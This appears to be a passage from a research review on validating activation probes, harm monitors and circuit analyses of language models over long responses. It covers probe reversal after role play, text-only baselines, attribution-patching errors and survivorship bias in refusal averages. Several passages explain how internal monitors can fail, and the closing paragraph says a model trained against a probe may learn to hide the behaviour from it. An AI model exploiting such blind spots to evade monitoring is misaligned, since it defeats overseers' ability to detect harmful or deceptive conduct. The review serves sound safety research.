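Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction for factual truth keeps its meaning as a conversation grows. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They showed it yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. A linear probe learned to separate true answers from false ones, so a high score means "factual". They summarise the result as a margin:

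margin = Σ over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

If the probe scores a question's true answer at 2 and its false answer at −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −0.5 and 1, the question adds −1.5, and the probe now scores the false answer as more factual.

The margin for new science questions turned negative after a very short conversation in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model's side contained two false answers. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labelled by what is true, to get a direction that remained reliable under that instruction.

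The next experiment used two longer, replayed conversations. One was a published discussion of whether the model is conscious, and the other was a role play in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's own topic. Talking to Gemma directly about consciousness gave a similar result. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed in either replayed conversation.

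Gemma's answers changed along with the probe's readings. The model's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent with no earlier conversation to zero after the role play. On consciousness questions it fell from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent, but on general questions only from 99 to 95. The probe may therefore have kept tracking what the model would assert in its current role, even when that was false. If so, it could still help predict the model's next claim, but it would fail as a lie detector. Lampinen and colleagues also favour the explanation that the model was playing a role, rather than that its "beliefs" had changed.

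The effect of steering can reverse too. The researchers found a second direction, at the token before the answer, that pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty conversation. After the chakra role play, the same push made the model answer "No" more often. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed the model towards "Yes", so steering that works in one long context may not work in another.

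The study covers a few conversations, some chosen to be dramatic, and measures change between turns. A chain of thought several thousand tokens long also builds up context, so a probe could drift within a single response. These experiments don't show that this happens.

As a control, researchers can validate the probe again at late positions. They can cut finished responses at tokens 100, 500 and 2,000, add the same questions with known answers at each cut, and calculate the AUROC separately for each. An AUROC well below 0.5 at a late cut means the direction has reversed. The questions have to concern the topic of the response, because the probe would have passed on general questions in both of the replayed conversations. For a harm probe, researchers can instead use labelled harmful and harmless passages from late in real responses.

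The researcher should also check whether the scores have shifted overall. If the two answers move from 2 and −1 to −1 and −4, they keep their ranking, but both now fall below a threshold of 0. Lampinen and colleagues saw some shift of this kind in the consciousness conversation, where all answers moved towards "non-factual".

### Whether the probe depends on more than the words

Once a response contains 500 tokens of dangerous instructions, a simple text classifier could recognise it, so a probe that flags it may reveal little about the model. The text and the model's weights determine everything in the activations, unless someone is steering the model. The probe's score is more informative about the model when it depends on something this model has learned to compute than when it depends only on words that any classifier could use.

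Tests on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, show that wording alone can often separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one separated new prompts from the same datasets with an AUROC of about 0.9 even near random initialisation, before the model could have learned anything about harm. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but scores for violence and privacy stayed close to 1. The nearly untrained checkpoint fell to about chance only on test sets whose harmless prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones.

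Researchers can run a similar check on any probe by training a new probe on the activations of a randomly initialized network of the same design. Random layers still preserve information about the input tokens. If the real model's probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the random model's has 0.93, the 0.95 is weak evidence of a learned concept. If the random model's probe reaches only 0.60, training has clearly added something, but that could be a better representation of the topic rather than an intention to refuse or deceive.

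Text-only baselines need less compute. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about a text's authorship, compares its probes with four such baselines, based on character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average input embedding before any layer processes it. For a trajectory, each baseline should use only the text up to the token being scored.

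Another possibility is that the probe's score depends only on the request. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a detector that reads the last layer of a vision-language model and switches on a small set of safety weights when its unsafety score passes a threshold. The test used pairs of response openings to the same prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. In each pair, one opening refused or redirected the request, and the other showed willingness to comply. For Qwen3.5-9B, the detector flagged 92.0 per cent of the unsafe openings, and 88.5 per cent of the openings it flagged were unsafe.

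A detector that used only the prompt would have given both openings in a pair the same score, so this one must use the response. But the test doesn't separate the model's state from its words, because a refusal and an offer to help are worded differently. Training a word-frequency classifier on similar material and testing it on these pairs would show how much the activations add beyond word frequencies.

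Another control is to replay the text in a second model and train a probe on that model's activations to predict what the first model did. If this probe does as well as one trained on the first model's activations, the signal probably doesn't depend on anything particular to the first model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer questions correctly. On the full test sets, the best probe on another model matched the model's own probe in mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions.

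That result is less conclusive than it looks, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80 per cent of questions. A probe on Gemma could therefore predict Llama's success by detecting whether Gemma would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues also scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent over probes on the other model's activations for factual questions, but none for mathematics. Part of the factual gap may come from the method, because when only one model is right, a probe that detects the other model's success will make the wrong prediction about the first.

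The corresponding safety test would use harmful requests that one model refuses and another answers. The replay would need to stop before the wording reveals the outcome, perhaps midway through the thinking. If the two probes performed equally well, that would weaken a claim that the probe had found an intention that a reader couldn't see. The probe could still be useful as a harm monitor, which only has to recognise harmful text.

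### Components that matter later in the response

An attention head's trajectory is also harder to interpret late in a response. He and colleagues chose L21H14 and L26H04 by what they contribute at the end of the prompt. If L21H14 contributes little at token 2,000, the model may have stopped refusing, or other heads may now be producing the refusal.

To find out which heads matter later in a response, a researcher can repeat the attribution at positions fixed in advance, such as the sentence openings nearest tokens 500 and 2,000. At each position, the researcher picks two plausible next words, such as "However" and the word that would continue the answer, and ranks all the heads by their contribution to the difference between the two words' logits. The researcher then ablates the top heads at that position to test whether they matter there. Ranking all the heads requires every head's output,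 which takes far more storage than two saved scores.

The overlap between two lists is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. If the top 20 heads at the start and the top 20 at token 2,000 have eight in common, the overlap is 8/32, or 0.25. Two random lists of 20 heads drawn from 1,024 would share 0.4 heads on average, so eight is far more than expected by chance, but 12 of the original heads have dropped out.

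Finding different circuits at different points in a response does not show that the model has switched circuits, because searches can return different circuits for exactly the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, a small older model, for circuits that supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence about one person giving something to another. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every connection outside it set to zero, each circuit still favoured the right name in all the test sentences. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, though random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections found were in every circuit.

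These results show that many small circuits can do the task, but are weaker evidence that the full model uses all of them. The task is only a choice between two names, and the search could assemble a circuit that normally contributes little. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6 to 34 per cent. A stricter definition of the behaviour gives more consistent circuits, though still not a unique one.

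Redundancy can also cause ablation to miss important connections. Chen and colleagues found three connections that together reached 86.7 per cent accuracy with everything else removed. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Testing one connection at a time would have missed all three. Something similar could explain why *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no single head that mattered for refusal.

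A useful control is to measure how much the list of circuit components varies across similar requests at the same token position. The same attribution method selected different GPT-2 circuits when only the names in the sentences changed. If two sets of similar requests have an overlap of 0.3 at the first token, an overlap of 0.25 between the first token and token 2,000 is little evidence of change. If the two sets have an overlap of 0.8 at the first token, the drop to 0.25 probably reflects a real change.

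Repeating activation patching at many positions takes a lot of compute, so attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, is an attractive alternative. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects.

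One GPT-2 head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Merrill and Srivastava check the estimate by actually patching the top-ranked heads, which removes false positives but can't recover a head ranked too low to be tested.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which don't respond in proportion to the size of the change. Their correction adds a term for this. If δ is the change in the activation, M the output being measured, ∇M its gradient and H the matrix of its second derivatives, then

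estimate = ∇M · δ

corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |∇M · δ|

Suppose M is a², and the patch changes a from 1 to 2. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true change is 3. The extra term is 1, which corrects the error exactly, and the reliability score is 1/2 = 0.5. Despite its name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. The misranked GPT-2 head had a score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

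In tests on Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, about a third of them correctly. The correction can also overshoot when the change is large. On one task, the correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, and splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18 per cent.

The method so far covers changes to a single token. Replacing a whole sentence late in a response usually changes more of the activations, so attribution patching could have larger errors there, but Zhang and Wang don't measure them. A cautious researcher would use attribution patching only to narrow the search. They would then patch the highest-ranked heads at each position, the heads with unreliable estimates, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many important heads the search missed.

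### Averages after the refusals have ended

Refusals are usually short, so they drop out first when scores are averaged across responses at each token position. If they end at different points, the refusal signal can appear to fade gradually. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 and complies with 40. A third of the refusals end at token 20, a third at token 35 and the rest at token 50. On a probe where a high score means "refusing", every refusal scores 0.9 at every token. The compliant responses score 0.2 up to token 50 and 0.3 after that.

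| Tokens | Responses still running | Refusals among them | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 100 | 60 | 0.62 |
| 21–35 | 80 | 40 | 0.55 |
| 36–50 | 60 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 51 onwards | 40 | 0 | 0.30 |

The average falls by half, although no refusal weakened and the only scores that changed went up.

An efficiency test by Ma and colleagues roughly shows how much response lengths can differ. They timed three versions of a model on the same 20 harmful requests. Multiplying their seconds per response by their tokens per second gives about 246 tokens per response for the original model, 183 with the safety weights switched on only when needed, and 68 with the weights always on. They attribute the difference between the original model and the always-on version to the original's detailed unsafe answers and the other's short safe ones. A comparison at token 150 would therefore include many responses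 from the original model but probably few from the always-on version.

The loss of refusals also makes it harder to validate a probe at late positions. In the example, no refusals remain at token 500, so researchers cannot calculate an AUROC for refusal versus compliance. A correlation between a head and a probe over those tokens would also describe only compliant responses. To test probes at late positions, researchers need requests that lead to long refusals for a refusal probe, and harmless answers as long as the harmful ones for a harm probe.

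A live monitor can also bias the sample of long responses. If it stops every response it flags, the harmful responses still running at token 500 are the ones it scored too low to stop. Their average score will therefore be lower than that of harmful responses at the same point in unmonitored text. Running the monitor afterwards on complete responses generated without it avoids this bias.

Researchers can report how many responses remain at each position and plot refusals and compliant answers separately. They can also follow a fixed group of responses from the start. In the example, following the 40 long responses would show their true rise from 0.2 to 0.3, but the result would apply only to requests that the model answered.

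Weighting can sometimes restore the original mixture. If six of the 60 refusals had continued past token 50, counting each of them ten times would bring refusals back to 60 per cent of the total, though those six could stand in for the rest only if they resembled them. Weighting cannot work if no refusals continue past that point. Forcing the model to keep writing after a refusal would supply the missing tokens, but the measurements would then come from text the model would not normally have written.

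Training a model to keep a probe's score low can change what the score means, because the model may learn to represent the same behaviour in a form the probe doesn't detect. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists this kind of activation manipulation as a general weakness of internal monitoring.
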